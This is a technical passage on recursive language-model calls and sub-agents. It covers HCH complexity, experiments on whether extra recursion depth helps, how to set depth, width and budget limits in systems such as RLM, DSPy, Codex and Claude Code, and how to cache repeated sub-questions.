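The twenty-step example is small. In the full construction, the length of the question limits only the number of digits in the step number, so the machine can run for exponentially many steps. The number of calls is exponential in the number of steps, so the running time is *doubly exponential*. Storing the answers reduces it to singly exponential.

If the question has room for a step number with 20 binary digits, the machine can run for 2^20 steps, or about a million. Without stored answers, the number of calls can have more than 401,000 digits. Storing answers reduces it to at most about 1.1 trillion. That many calls would cost more than $1.6 billion with the cheap model. An ordinary laptop can run a Turing machine for a million steps in less than a second.

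One more binary digit doubles the number of steps, which roughly squares the number of calls made without a table but only quadruples the number of different questions. Memoization removes an enormous amount of work, but a trillion different questions remain, which is still too many to answer in practice. A better cache can't reduce that number because none of those questions is a repeat.

Storing answers cuts the total work but doesn't make the tree any shallower. The answer about step 1,000,000 depends on an answer about step 999,999, and so on back to the start. At 20 seconds per call, that chain takes about 231 days, even if all other calls run in parallel with it.

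The table also takes up memory. Plain recursion runs one call at a time and keeps only a stack of unfinished calls, one for each level. For the 20-step machine, that means 21 unfinished calls, compared with up to 441 stored answers in the table. For the million-step machine, it means a million, compared with up to 1.1 trillion. The difference is most striking in a shallow tree, where a run of fixed depth needs only a few contexts' worth of memory at a time, but a table with room for every question that might fit in a context would be exponentially large.

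Many of the stored answers soon become useless. Someone working forwards from step 0 would need only the answers about the latest step and could discard the rest. Those answers would amount to a copy of the tape, so this person would in effect be running the machine normally. The participants in weak HCH have to work backwards because none of them can hold the tape, and the table supplies the memory they lack. A system that has room for such a table could often store its working notes there and use a simple loop instead.

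### Strong HCH and what "access" leaves out

Strong HCH lets a question contain a pointer to a text of any length, which removes the difficulty with the tape. In the proof for this version, each cell of the tape has pointers to its neighbours. A worker reads the symbol under the head, applies the rules, follows one pointer if the head moves, and passes everything to a fresh copy. Each call makes only one sub-call, so twenty steps take 21 calls with no repetition, and the tape can be as long as the computation requires. Strong HCH can therefore solve every yes-or-no problem that some computer program can always settle in finite time, a class that complexity theorists call R.

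Weak HCH can work in the same way whenever the whole tape fits into a question. The 93 million calls arise because the questions are too small to hold the state of the computation, so the workers must repeatedly reconstruct it from fragments. Before adding a cache to a tree full of repeated questions, it is worth checking whether larger questions or pointers would prevent the repetition.

In these results, a method "accesses" a class of problems if the people involved have a strategy, with a manageable amount of work for each person, under which a *perfectly trained* model answers every problem in the class correctly. The definition doesn't account for how long the model takes or what it costs to run, and it allows no mistakes.

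Critics object that nobody can build the perfect model that the definition assumes, because no physical machine can solve large EXPTIME problems in a reasonable time. An argument that the perfect model is safe might therefore fail for any real one. Defenders concede that real systems need guarantees that also hold for imperfect models. They use the complexity classes to compare what different methods could compute in theory. The classes are useful for this because they show that adding pointers is enough to move from EXPTIME for weak HCH to R for strong HCH.

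A complexity class describes how the time or memory a job needs grows with its size, so it is less useful for planning a job of one particular size. People can solve a logic puzzle with ten conditions even though nobody knows a fast method for large puzzles of the same type, and they can't multiply a trillion numbers by hand even though multiplication is in P. It is more useful to estimate how much the system has to remember at once, how many different questions it has to answer, and how long the longest chain of dependent questions is.

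## Measuring whether extra depth helps

Complexity theory can show that a task might need many levels of sub-calls, but finding out whether a particular model will use those levels well takes an experiment. Researchers usually raise the depth limit, keep the questions the same, and compare accuracy and cost. Several groups published such comparisons in 2026, and the results depend heavily on the task and the model.

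### Four tasks at four depth limits

In the May 2026 version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues tested RLMs with depth limits from 0 to 3. One setup used GPT-5 at the root and the cheaper GPT-5-mini below it. The other used Qwen3-Coder, an open model, at every level.

The first of the four tasks, CodeQA, consists of multiple-choice questions about code repositories of up to 4.2 million tokens. BrowseComp-Plus has 150 questions that each require combining facts from several documents in a set of 1,000. OOLONG has 50 questions about a list of 131,000 tokens, such as whether one type of entry is more common than another, so the model has to classify nearly every line. OOLONG-Pairs has 20 queries about a shorter list, and for each one the model must list every pair of users who meet some condition. Its score, F1, is high only if most of the listed pairs are correct and few correct pairs are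 missing.

The table gives each score out of 100, with the mean cost per question in brackets.

| Task and model | Limit 0 | Limit 1 | Limit 2 | Limit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOLONG-Pairs, GPT-5 | 43.9 ($0.69) | 58.0 ($0.33) | 65.5 ($0.33) | 76.0 ($0.39) |
| OOLONG, GPT-5 | 36.0 ($0.37) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 56.5 ($1.10) | 58.0 ($0.51) |
| BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5 | 88.0 ($0.44) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 92.0 ($0.55) | 92.0 ($0.51) |
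| CodeQA, GPT-5 | 58.0 ($0.18) | 62.0 ($0.11) | 66.0 ($0.15) | 58.0 ($0.15) |
| OOLONG-Pairs, Qwen3-Coder | 17.3 ($1.77) | 23.1 ($1.02) | 19.0 ($1.61) | 21.1 ($1.67) |
| OOLONG, Qwen3-Coder | 43.5 ($0.32) | 48.0 ($0.61) | 26.0 ($1.03) | 32.0 ($0.80) |
| BrowseComp-Plus, Qwen3-Coder | 46.0 ($0.82) | 44.7 ($0.84) | 68.0 ($1.05) | 68.7 ($1.10) |
| CodeQA, Qwen3-Coder | 66.0 ($0.18) | 56.0 ($0.92) | 54.0 ($1.88) | 44.0 ($1.65) |

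GPT-5 gained most on OOLONG-Pairs, where its score rose with each increase in the limit and the mean cost was lower at limit 3 than at limit 0. It isn't obvious what the deeper levels contributed. In one run the paper describes, sub-calls classified the lines in batches and Python code then formed the pairs, which needs only one level.

Qwen3-Coder did worse on CodeQA with every increase in the limit, and its mean cost rose about ninefold. Zhang and colleagues blame syntax errors. Qwen3-Coder often writes code that doesn't run, and from limit 2 upwards the sub-calls can write code too, so the same fault can occur at every level. This explanation is plausible, but they counted the errors only in runs with a limit of 1, and it doesn't explain why the same model gained 23 points on BrowseComp-Plus when the limit rose from 1 to 2. Across the four tasks, Qwen3-Coder's average score changed little,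 from 43.2 at limit 0 to 41.5 at limit 3.

Some of these differences are probably noise. CodeQA seems to have 50 questions, since its scores are even numbers. If so, a score near 60% has a standard error of about 7 points, and GPT-5's results there are compatible with depth making no difference. Qwen3-Coder's 22-point fall on CodeQA is a little over twice the standard error of the difference. Its gain on BrowseComp-Plus is about four times the standard error, which is much harder to explain by chance.

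The costs are even less certain. GPT-5's mean of $1.10 on OOLONG at limit 2 has a standard deviation of $3.25, so a few very expensive runs must account for much of the total. With 50 runs, the standard error of that mean is about $0.46, and the apparent increase from $0.43 could be chance. At limit 3, the paper gives the same mean and standard deviation for OOLONG and BrowseComp-Plus, $0.51 ± $0.54, which may be a copying error. At limit 1, the median RLM run cost less than the median direct call to the model, although the RLM's mean was higher.

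One Qwen3-Coder run on OOLONG-Pairs shows how repeated work can make a run expensive. The model stored a list of pairs in a variable early on. It then checked the list, started the classification again with new sub-calls, and repeated this five times. Finally, it ignored the stored list and wrote out a wrong answer. The run cost $1.12 in total.

Raising the depth limit from 1 to 2 also changes the instructions. At limits of 2 and above, they describe an extra function that starts a complete new RLM and include advice on when to use it. Only the step from 2 to 3 changes the permitted depth alone.

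### A reproduction in which depth hurt

Daren Wang's *Think, But Don't Overthink*, from March 2026, reports much worse results. Wang tested two open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, with 20 questions and a single run per condition. The tasks were OOLONG and S-NIAH, a simple retrieval task in which the model has to find one phrase or number in a long text about other things.

| Task and model | Direct call | Limit 1 | Limit 2 |
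|---|---|---|---|
| Simple retrieval, DeepSeek v3.2 | 100 | 85 | 70 |
| Simple retrieval, Kimi K2 | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| OOLONG, DeepSeek v3.2 | 0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
| OOLONG, Kimi K2 | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 |

The direct call gives the model the whole text and no Python session, so it differs from limit 0 in the other experiment. Moving from the direct call to limit 1 adds both the session and the sub-calls.

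With 20 questions, DeepSeek's drop from 85% to 70% is three answers. If the second level made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about 45% of the time. The drop from 100% to 70% is six answers, and chance would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time. The data are therefore fairly good evidence that the RLM program hurt DeepSeek on simple retrieval, but little evidence that the second level made it worse.

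DeepSeek's average time on simple retrieval rose from 3.6 seconds for a direct call to 89.3 seconds with a depth limit of 1 and 344.5 seconds with a limit of 2. These three points can't establish the exponential growth that Wang claims. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor at each step, and here the factors are about 25 and 4. The first step also replaces a single call with a different kind of program, so only the second step shows the effect of adding a level. That gives one ratio, which is consistent with almost any curve.

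Token use doesn't suggest an exponentially growing call tree either. It fell from 25,200 per question at limit 1 to 20,100 at limit 2, while the time nearly quadrupled. Wang attributes this to some runs crashing early and others making their calls one after another.

The zero for DeepSeek on OOLONG is misleading. Wang checked the answers and found that the model had got them right but had written long explanations instead of the required "Answer: number", so the scoring program rejected them. The rise from 0 to 42.1 at limit 1 therefore can't show how much recursion improved the model's reasoning. Kimi K2's RLM runs, by contrast, all failed at first because the program couldn't read answers that came with the model's reasoning attached. Wang fixed this by changing the code that extracts the answers.

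Wang describes three ways in which runs failed:

- The model answered from memory. Asked for the "special magic numbers" in a text, DeepSeek at limit 2 listed 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which are the magic numbers of nuclear physics. (The question asked for the magic numbers "for unknown", which looks like a blank that the test script failed to fill in and may have encouraged the mistake.)
- The model confused its working code with its answer. Kimi K2 returned a line of Python that would have printed the answer instead of the answer itself. That example comes from limit 1, so a second level isn't needed to cause it.
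- The model kept checking. In the 741.5-second run mentioned earlier, DeepSeek also wrote out long explanations in place of the required answer.

The two sets of experiments conflict less than their conclusions do. OOLONG is the only task on which both varied the depth limit. Raising the limit from 1 to 2 on that task barely changed GPT-5's score and lowered the scores of the other three models. The large gains from depth came on OOLONG-Pairs and BrowseComp-Plus, which Wang didn't test. Wang also used shorter OOLONG texts, of at most about 65,000 tokens, and a model has less to gain from dividing the work on shorter texts.

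The results probably also depend on the models used. Every additional session gives a model another chance to write broken code or return an answer in the wrong form. All four models date from 2025, and today's strongest models write much better code, so both experiments may overstate this problem for anyone building a system now.

### Permitted depth and used depth

GPT-5's mean cost on OOLONG-Pairs was only six cents higher at a depth limit of 3 than at a limit of 1, even though a tree of sub-calls can grow exponentially. This is probably because the limit allows deeper calls but doesn't require them, so the model may have kept to plain sub-calls most of the time.

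Suppose the root makes 20 sub-calls. With a depth limit of 2, each of them could make 20 more, for a total of 1 + 20 + 400 = 421 calls. But if 18 of the 20 answer directly and the other two make two sub-calls each, the run has 1 + 20 + 4 = 25 calls, four more than with a limit of 1. The effective branching factor at that level is 4/20, or 0.2. If it stayed at 0.2 further down, removing the limit would raise the expected total to 26.

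Counting calls can understate the increase, because a sub-call with its own session may query the model many times. If the root and the two sub-calls that branch each take ten rounds, requests to the model rise by 73%, from 30 at limit 1 to 52 at limit 2, while the number of calls rises by 19%.

This explanation is an inference, because Zhang and colleagues give the number of sub-calls only for limit 1, and their results don't show how many levels the deeper runs used. The costs strongly support it, though. On OOLONG, Qwen3-Coder averaged about 500 sub-calls in successful runs at limit 1. If each had started a session and made 500 more, a single run would have had 250,000 calls on the bottom level. But the mean cost rose only from $0.61 to $1.03. Either very few sub-calls branched, or the model divided the work quite differently once it had the longer instructions.

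The depth that runs actually reach also affects how to interpret the scores. GPT-5 gained 10.5 points on OOLONG-Pairs when the depth limit rose from 2 to 3 and nothing else changed. If few of its runs reached the third level, most of that gain must be random variation, which is quite possible with 20 queries. Checking this would require records of the runs.

*Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) gives more direct evidence from DOLORES, an agent that writes code and can call itself with no limit on depth. Over 14,148 runs with three models, the deepest level reached averaged 2.9. Only 12 runs went beyond depth 10, and all of them finished. DOLORES still used 12.9 times as many tokens on average as the methods it was compared with. A shallow tree can use many tokens if it is very wide or if each call does a lot of work.

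The researchers also gave DOLORES five to ten worked examples of how to split up the problems in each benchmark. The models may have copied the depth of those examples, so other instructions could produce deeper or shallower trees. The program in *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) has a default limit of 3 and likewise lets a sub-agent choose whether to start sub-agents of its own when it meets a complicated entry.

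### Depth with a fixed number of agents

A deeper tree can also arrange the same number of agents differently. In *When to Use Subagents*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) varied the depth limit from 1 to 3 and, separately, the maximum number of agents from 2 to 6. They used DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much newer model than those in the RLM experiments. Their two benchmarks were AgentIF-OneDay, which consists of everyday office-style tasks, and Deep Research Bench II, which consists of research reports.

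| Benchmark, at most four agents | Limit 1 | Limit 2 | Limit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentIF-OneDay, score | 71.80 | 66.39 | 63.17 |
| AgentIF-OneDay, input tokens | 185 million | 261 million | 272 million |
| Deep Research Bench II, score | 55.23 | 54.88 | 52.21 |
| Deep Research Bench II, input tokens | 2,745 million | 3,102 million | 2,993 million |

Raising the limit from 1 to 2 lowered the score in all eight comparisons, which covered three, four, five and six agents on each benchmark. Raising it from 2 to 3 lowered the score in four of six comparisons. The individual differences are often small, but a drop in all eight comparisons is unlikely to be due to chance.

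The maximum includes the agent at the top, so with four agents, the only way to reach depth 3 is a chain in which each agent delegates to one other. A higher depth limit therefore added no agents. It only let the same few work further from the original task, where each handover can lose information. This is good evidence against long chains of delegation, but much weaker evidence about systems in which depth lets more agents take part.

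Sub-agents still improved scores on some benchmarks. On AgentIF-OneDay, a single agent scored 53.57, while up to four agents at limit 1 scored 71.80 with about the same number of input tokens. On Deep Research Bench II, a single agent scored 51.49, up to two agents scored 51.18, and up to four scored 55.23. On two programming benchmarks, the same system did no better than a single agent or only marginally better. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the way steps depend on each other. Some tasks divide into parts with only one connection between them, so a sub-agent can do its part with little background. In programming, a later step often depends on many earlier ones, so wherever the system divides the work, some agent lacks information it needs.

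### Models trained to recurse

The models in these comparisons had to work out from their instructions how to delegate. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li instead trained models to delegate, using problems that have a natural recursive solution.

The first experiment used satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each variable can meet every condition in a list. A model with 3 billion parameters learned from records of a standard search method. Each call receives the problem and the choices made so far, sets one more variable, and passes the rest to a sub-call. If the sub-call finds no solution, the caller tries the opposite value. The depth of the call tree therefore depends on how many variables the search has to set.

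The test used 100 new puzzles at each of three levels of difficulty. The model answered 98% of the easy ones correctly, 95% of the medium ones and 64% of the hard ones. It had trained only on easy and medium puzzles, which had at most 30 conditions, while the hard ones had 31 to 50. Guessing would score 50%, so the model kept some of its skill on the hard puzzles but lost most of its advantage over guessing. Qwen3-235B, a far larger model without this training, scored 88.0%, 64.8% and 51.4%. This comparison can't separate the effect of recursion from that of training, because no model was trained on the same searches without recursion.

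In the second experiment, the researchers trained three small models of identical size on the same game-tree searches for Go on a 4-by-4 board. The first model wrote out the entire search in a single context. The second erased finished parts and kept summaries, and the third used recursive calls, with a separate context for each position.

| Measure | Entire search in one context | One context with summaries | Recursive calls |
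|---|---|---|---|
| Correct search, similar to training | 73.4% | 71.0% | 91.8% |
| Correct search, longer than in training | 1.0% | 5.6% | 38.5% |
| Correct winner, similar to training | 96.9% | 96.5% | 99.2% |
| Largest context, in tokens | 16,356 | 595 | 54 |

The three methods do almost equally well at naming the winner, but their searches differ much more, especially the long ones. A model can often name the winner without carrying out a valid search, because the board is small and there are only two possible answers.

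In both experiments, recursion kept the largest context small but did not save work, since the total number of tokens grew rapidly with the size of the problem. The experiments show that a model can learn to use deep recursion, but neither varied a depth limit, so they don't measure how much each extra level helps.

*Recursive Agent Optimization* also found that depth can help after training. It trained a model with 4 billion parameters on a crafting game in which making an item may first require making its ingredients, which may need crafted ingredients of their own. Training tasks had ingredient trees of depth 4 to 6, with a recursion limit of 6. At a limit of 12, the trained model could also solve tasks with trees of depth 7 to 9, and it delegated up to 10 levels deep. As in the Go experiment, but unlike in most office tasks, every sub-problem has the same form as the original, so a model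 that learns to split one level well can apply the same skill at the next.

### How to test depth on a real task

The results for one task or model are a poor guide to another, so anyone planning to use deep recursion should measure whether it helps on their own questions. The test should use the same questions, models and instructions at every depth limit. Keeping the instructions the same is simple in an RLM, because those written for deep recursion also work at a limit of 1, where every request for a new RLM becomes a plain model call.

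Using the same questions at every depth limit makes small effects easier to detect. Suppose that, out of 200 questions, raising the limit from 1 to 2 corrects 30 wrong answers and spoils 10 right ones. The gain is 10 points, with a standard error of about 3. With 20 questions, three corrected and one spoiled would give the same 10-point gain, but the standard error would be about 10. A model's answers also vary from run to run, so it helps to repeat each condition several times.

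For each call, the log should record which call made it, its level, the text of the question, the tokens used, the start and end times, and whether the program could read the answer. From this it is easy to calculate the used depth, the effective branching factor at each level and the share of questions that are distinct. Costs need a median and a 95th percentile as well as a mean. Several patterns have a likely explanation:

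| When the limit rises | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Used depth stays the same | Any change in the score is noise or comes from the instructions |
| Calls increase, but distinct questions hardly do | The model is checking or repeating earlier work |
| Time rises, but tokens don't | Calls are waiting for one another |
| Mean cost rises, but the median doesn't | A few runs are out of control |
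| The score falls and unreadable answers increase | The problem is the format, not necessarily the reasoning |

To measure whether a second level helps, researchers can take the questions on which the model used it when allowed and compare those answers with its answers to the same questions at limit 1. This is fairer than comparing the scores of runs grouped by used depth. Models tend to go deeper on harder questions, so deep runs may score worse even if the extra levels help.

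The test also needs a direct call with no recursion, which may score higher than every version of the tree. In *DAR* (2026), which tests how well models apply written rules, GPT-5.1 scored 0.863 on a set of airline problems when asked directly and 0.125 as an RLM. On a task with numerical answers, its score fell from 0.692 to 0.114. On a task with two possible answers, the scores were almost equal, at 0.700 and 0.683.

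If the direct call does worse, it should get the same budget before the difference is attributed to recursion. On OOLONG, GPT-5 scored 44.0 for $0.14 when called directly and 56.0 for $0.43 as an RLM at limit 1. The RLM's budget would have paid for three direct calls and a vote on their answers, or for one call to a stronger model or with more reasoning. Zhang and colleagues don't include such a comparison in their results.

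The DOLORES paper compares DOLORES with the strongest competing method on each of four benchmarks, running that method 3 to 10 times per question to match DOLORES's token use and choosing the most common answer. Voting changed the competing methods' scores by at most 0.024, because separate runs tended to fail in similar ways. DOLORES stayed clearly ahead on three benchmarks, but on the fourth it led by only 0.346 to 0.337.

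Two methods can differ in other ways even when spending is equal. DOLORES had worked examples in which people showed it how to split the problems, and without them its scores fell by an average of 70%. Its advantage therefore depended on those examples, so a fair test of depth would give the single call equally good guidance.

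## Setting limits on depth, width and spending

Even when tests show that extra levels usually help, a single run can grow far beyond the average. When Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-Coder the instructions they had written for GPT-5, it tried to make a sub-call for everything, and basic tasks led to thousands of sub-calls. They then added a line warning it against making too many. A warning makes such runs rarer but can't rule them out, and successful runs on OOLONG still averaged about 500 sub-calls. The program that carries out the calls has to enforce the limit for it to hold whatever the model writes.

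### What each limit bounds

| Limit | What it bounds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | Levels below the first call | Sub-calls on each level |
| Sub-calls per call | Width at each branch | Number of levels |
| Turns per call | How often one call can go back to its model | Sub-calls started in each turn |
| Calls running at once | Load on the system and speed of spending | Total number of calls |
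| Total budget | Cost of the whole run | How the calls divide it |

Capping the cost of a run requires limits on both depth and the number of sub-calls per call. With only a depth limit, one loop in a model's code can start any number of sub-calls, and a chain of single calls can go on forever if depth is unlimited. A run with a depth of at most 4 and at most five sub-calls per call can't exceed 781 calls. Allowing 20 sub-calls per call raises that maximum to 168,421 calls, or about $20,000 at the earlier price of 12 cents per call.

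Limiting how many calls run at once limits how fast a system spends money, but doesn't cap the total. Suppose a system allows 20 calls at a time, and each takes 20 seconds and costs 12 cents. It can then make 3,600 calls and spend $432 every hour for as long as the run lasts.

Reaching a depth limit usually restricts what a call can do but doesn't end the run. At the limit, an RLM that tries to call another RLM gets a plain model call instead. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the coding agent Claude Code doesn't give a sub-agent at the limit the tool for starting others, so the sub-agent does its remaining work itself. A question that needed dividing may then get a poor answer.

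By default, DSPy allows 50 sub-calls per run, counting every prompt in a batch separately. Further requests return an error to the model, which can still use ordinary code to combine the replies it has. The successful Qwen3-Coder runs on OOLONG averaged ten times as many sub-calls, so this default would have interrupted many of them.

*Using the RLM Client* describes a limit of 30 turns, after which the model is forced to give a final answer. DSPy stops after 20 turns, and a separate step then extracts the best answer it can find in the record of the run. When a sub-agent runs out of turns in Claude Code, its output is marked as partial, and the caller can resume the sub-agent later. The mark is useful because a forced answer may otherwise look like a finished one.

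### Handing a budget down the tree

A total budget needs some rule for dividing it. Ought's taxonomy describes one that Christiano had already used in his code for ALBA, an earlier alignment proposal. Each context has a budget, and a worker who asks a sub-question decides how much of hers it may use. With 1,000 calls, it works like this:

1. The top call counts as one, which leaves 999.
2. It asks its first sub-question and allows at most 300 calls for it.
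3. The sub-call treats the 300 as its own budget and divides it among its sub-questions in the same way.
4. It returns its answer and reports that its whole branch used 40 calls.
5. The top call deducts 40, which leaves 959. The 260 unused calls are available for other questions.

No branch can use more than its allowance, so the run can't exceed 1,000 calls. If several sub-calls run in parallel, the caller has to set aside each one's full allowance before starting it. Otherwise, five sub-calls that each received "everything that's left" could together use almost five times the budget.

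The same rule works for tokens, money or time. Counting calls is the easiest method but the least accurate, because one call may query its model once and another 30 times. Adding the allowance to the question makes stored answers harder to reuse, since the same question may arrive with different allowances.

Mosaic, the web app for Ought's 2018 sessions, used time budgets. Each question came with an amount of time that ran down while someone worked on it, and participants could pass some of that time to sub-questions they created. They had to work out whether to use all the time their branch had or return what they couldn't use well. They collected proposals for norms about this but did not yet follow them consistently. A model could likewise treat an allowance of 300 calls as a target.

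Ought came to prefer character limits, for instance 400 characters read and written per question, which make people divide a problem into small pieces. These limits don't cap the total cost and may increase it, because smaller pieces mean more questions.

### Dividing 1,000 calls

The depth of a call tree depends on how each call divides its budget. Suppose the first call has a budget of 1,000 calls, and every call counts itself and splits the rest equally among five sub-calls. The budget per call falls from 1,000 to 199, then 39, 7 and 1. A call with a budget of 1 must answer without sub-calls, so the tree ends at depth 4. It uses 781 calls, and the other 219 go unused because they are remainders too small to split among five sub-calls.

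| What each call does with its remaining budget | Deepest level reached |
|---|---|
| Splits it equally among five sub-calls | 4 |
| Gives half to one main sub-call | 8 |
| Gives 90% to one main sub-call | 40 |
| Gives one call each to four small questions and the rest to a fifth | 200 |
| Gives everything to one sub-call | 999 |

The equal split and the arrangement that reaches depth 200 both have five sub-calls per call and about the same total number of calls, so a budget of 1,000 calls covers either one. A depth cap of 4 allows only the equal split to finish.

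Equal splitting suits jobs that break into similar parts, such as summarising the chapters of a book. The size of the material largely determines how many levels such a job needs. The 10-million-token document in the earlier example needed two levels, so a cap of three would allow one extra and still stop most mistakes early.

An investigation may need to go deep but not wide. Suppose someone wants to trace a statistic back through a series of reports, each of which took it from an earlier one, without knowing how many there are. For each report, a call makes four small calls to check the figure and a fifth to examine the earlier report. With a depth cap of 4, the run stops after 21 calls and leaves 979 of its 1,000-call budget unused. With only the total budget, it can follow the trail through up to about 200 reports.

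Recursing 200 levels deep requires very reliable handovers between calls. If each level loses 1% of what matters, only about 13% remains at the end. A single call could avoid the handovers by following the trail in a loop, if its context has room for the notes and its turn limit is high enough. The default limits of 20 or 30 turns would stop it long before the 200th report.

For open-ended work, it makes sense to use a total budget as the main limit and set the depth cap well above the expected depth. The cap is still useful because a model that keeps passing the same question down unchanged can use up an entire 1,000-call budget in a single chain. A limit on sub-calls per call is most useful when the caller has to read every reply, because the limit can be set to the number of replies that fit in the caller's context.

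### Limits in current systems

Coding agents differ on whether a sub-agent can start its own sub-agents. Claude Code allows it by default, up to three layers below the main conversation, and users can change the limit or turn nesting off. A May 2026 version of OpenAI's *Subagents* lists a default depth of 1 for Codex, so only the main agent can delegate.

| System | Default depth limit | Other default limit |
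|---|---|---|
| RLM | 1 | 30 rounds per call |
| DSPy's RLM module | 1 | 20 rounds and 50 sub-calls per run |
| Codex (May 2026) | 1 | 6 agent threads open at once |
| Claude Code | 3 | 20 sub-agents running at once |
| OpenClaw | 5 | 5 active sub-agents per agent |

Depths in RLMs and coding agents aren't fully comparable because, at depth 1, an RLM's sub-call is a single request to a model, while a coding agent's sub-agent can use tools and work for many turns.

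OpenAI advises Codex users to keep the default depth limit unless they specifically need recursive delegation. With a higher limit, a broad instruction to delegate can make each new agent start several more, which uses more tokens and takes longer. The cap on open threads still applies but doesn't remove this risk. Claude Code doesn't limit the total number of sub-agents in a session. It allows 20 at once, but this limit doesn't apply under the "ultracode" setting, and resumed sub-agents can push the count past it.

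The effect of a limit also depends on whether it covers each agent or the whole session. Claude Code's limit of 20 covers the whole session. OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* describes a limit of five active sub-agents for each agent at any depth, with separate slots for each delegating agent to run them. With five levels, the defaults permit 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 sub-agents at once.

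Codex has since gained a shared token budget. *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026) gives an example of 100,000 tokens shared by all the sub-agents, which is enough for only nine calls of the size assumed in the earlier cost table. Cached input counts in full towards the budget although it costs 90% less, so a run can reach the token limit long before it has cost what its owner intended to spend.

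In Vaughan's illustration, a sub-agent's report leaves 5,000 tokens in the budget and triggers a warning. The parent starts another sub-task anyway, the budget runs out, and Codex aborts the turn. A caller should therefore reserve enough tokens to combine the replies it has. Ought's rule makes this easier because each sub-call can use only its own allowance, so the caller can keep the rest.

Many systems use cheaper models below the top call, as the RLM experiments with GPT-5 did. Anthropic suggests sending suitable tasks to faster, cheaper models such as Haiku, and OpenAI suggests GPT-5.6 Terra for lighter sub-agent work. In both Codex and Claude Code, general-purpose sub-agents use their parent's model by default, so users usually have to choose another model to save money. A cheaper model lowers the price of each call but doesn't limit the number of calls, which may rise if the model makes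 more mistakes and the caller has to retry.

The RLM code has optional caps on money, tokens, time and consecutive errors, all off by default. A run that exceeds a cap stops with an error. Zhang and colleagues call the best mechanisms for guardrails "highly underexplored". Caps can stop a run that is already too expensive, but they don't help a model decide which sub-questions are worth the money.

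### Signs of badly set limits

**Calls stop too early.** The log should record why each call stopped. If many calls end at a limit and their answers are worse than those from other calls on similarly difficult questions, the limit is probably too low. Zhang and colleagues had this problem with Qwen3-235B. In several runs, the model's reasoning used up the maximum output for a single call before it had finished its answer. Its OOLONG score rose only from 30% to 38% when it worked as a recursive language model (RLM).

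Some early answers have causes other than a limit. Models in the same experiments sometimes returned their plan as the final answer. In the Qwen3-Coder runs that the researchers collected for training, 16% of turns misused the final-answer marker. Raising a limit won't fix this, but checking the form of the answer before accepting it may help.

A model can keep verifying the same result, as Qwen3-Coder did in the OOLONG-Pairs run described earlier. A depth limit can't prevent this because the repeats can all happen at the same level, and 30 rounds allow many of them. A separate limit on checking would stop it sooner.

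**The first branch can use up the budget.** An RLM passes each new child RLM whatever remains of its parent's money and time. This limits total spending but reserves nothing for later children. If a top call has 999 calls left for five sub-questions and the first uses 900, the other four average fewer than 25 each. In the log, spending will fall sharply from the first sub-question to the last, even when the later ones are just as hard.

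Ought suggests giving each sub-question a small share of the calls at first and increasing it later. The top call could give each of the five questions 100 calls and keep 499 in reserve for those that need more. This works best if a sub-call can resume where it stopped, as in Claude Code, because starting again would waste the first 100 calls.

**A few expensive runs can account for much of the bill.** On OOLONG, a direct call to GPT-5 cost $0.14 on average, with a standard deviation of $0.02. RLM runs at a depth limit of 1 averaged $0.43, with a standard deviation of $0.85. If 48 of the 50 runs had cost $0.26 each and the other two $4.50 each, the mean and standard deviation would have been almost the same, and those two runs would have made up 42% of the bill.

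A small share of runs can account for most of the calls even when nothing has gone wrong. In the earlier example, where each call has an 18% chance of splitting into five, the average run takes 10 calls. About 7% of runs need more than 20, and they account for 82% of all calls. A cap of 20 calls per run would cut total spending by about two-thirds but leave those 7% unfinished.

The value of that trade depends on how often the expensive runs succeed. Zhang and colleagues attribute their outliers to the RLM struggling to find an answer, so stopping these runs early might lose few correct ones. In other systems, the longest runs may be the ones that solve the hardest questions. Before setting a cap, it is worth running a trial with generous limits to check how accurate the most expensive runs are.

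## Storing and reusing answers to repeated questions

Limits can stop a run that has grown too large, but they don't stop a call tree from computing the same answer hundreds of times. Caching prevents this, and in ordinary code it takes only two extra lines, as in Glück's program. With language models, it is harder to tell whether two questions are the same and whether one stored answer is good enough for every call that would reuse it.

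### The procedure

When a call asks a sub-question, the program that runs the tree does the following:

1. It builds a *key* from everything the sub-call can see or use: the text of the question, the instructions, the model and its settings, the tools, and the version of any file within reach.
2. It looks up the key in a table.
3. If the table has an answer (a *hit*), the program returns it without calling the model. Everything that would have happened below that question is saved too.
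4. If the table has no entry (a *miss*), the program marks the key as pending, calls the model and stores the answer.
5. If the key is already pending, another call has asked the same question. The new asker waits, and both receive the answer when it arrives.
6. If the call fails or stops at a limit, the program removes the mark and stores nothing, so that a waiting asker can try again.

When branches run in parallel, one branch may need to wait for an answer that another is already computing. If five branches ask the same question within the same few seconds, a table of finished answers won't contain the answer yet, and the program will compute it five times. Ought's *Patchwork*, a small command-line program for experimenting with HCH, records pending data and what is waiting for it.

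Waiting can also cause a deadlock. Suppose one branch is working on question A and needs the answer to B, while another is working on B and needs the answer to A. Each waits for the other forever. Checking whether a question repeats one above it in the tree doesn't detect this cycle, because A and B are in different branches. Before the program makes one question wait for another, it has to check whether the second is already waiting for the first, directly or through a chain of others.

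### How much it saves

The *hit rate*, h, is the share of lookups that find a stored answer. If each call produces b sub-questions, only b(1 - h) of them lead to new calls, so the effective branching factor is b(1 - h). With b = 5 and a hit rate of 50%, it is 2.5. A tree of depth 6 then needs 1 + 2.5 + 2.5^2 + ... + 2.5^6 calls, or about 406, compared with 19,531 without a cache. At 12 cents a call, the cost falls from $2,344 to about $49.

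| Hit rate at b = 5 | Effective branching factor | Calls at depth 6 | Calls at depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 19,531 | 12,207,031 |
| 25% | 3.75 | 3,792 | 749,913 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 406 | 15,894 |
| 70% | 1.5 | 32 | 171 |
| 80% | 1 | 7 | 11 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

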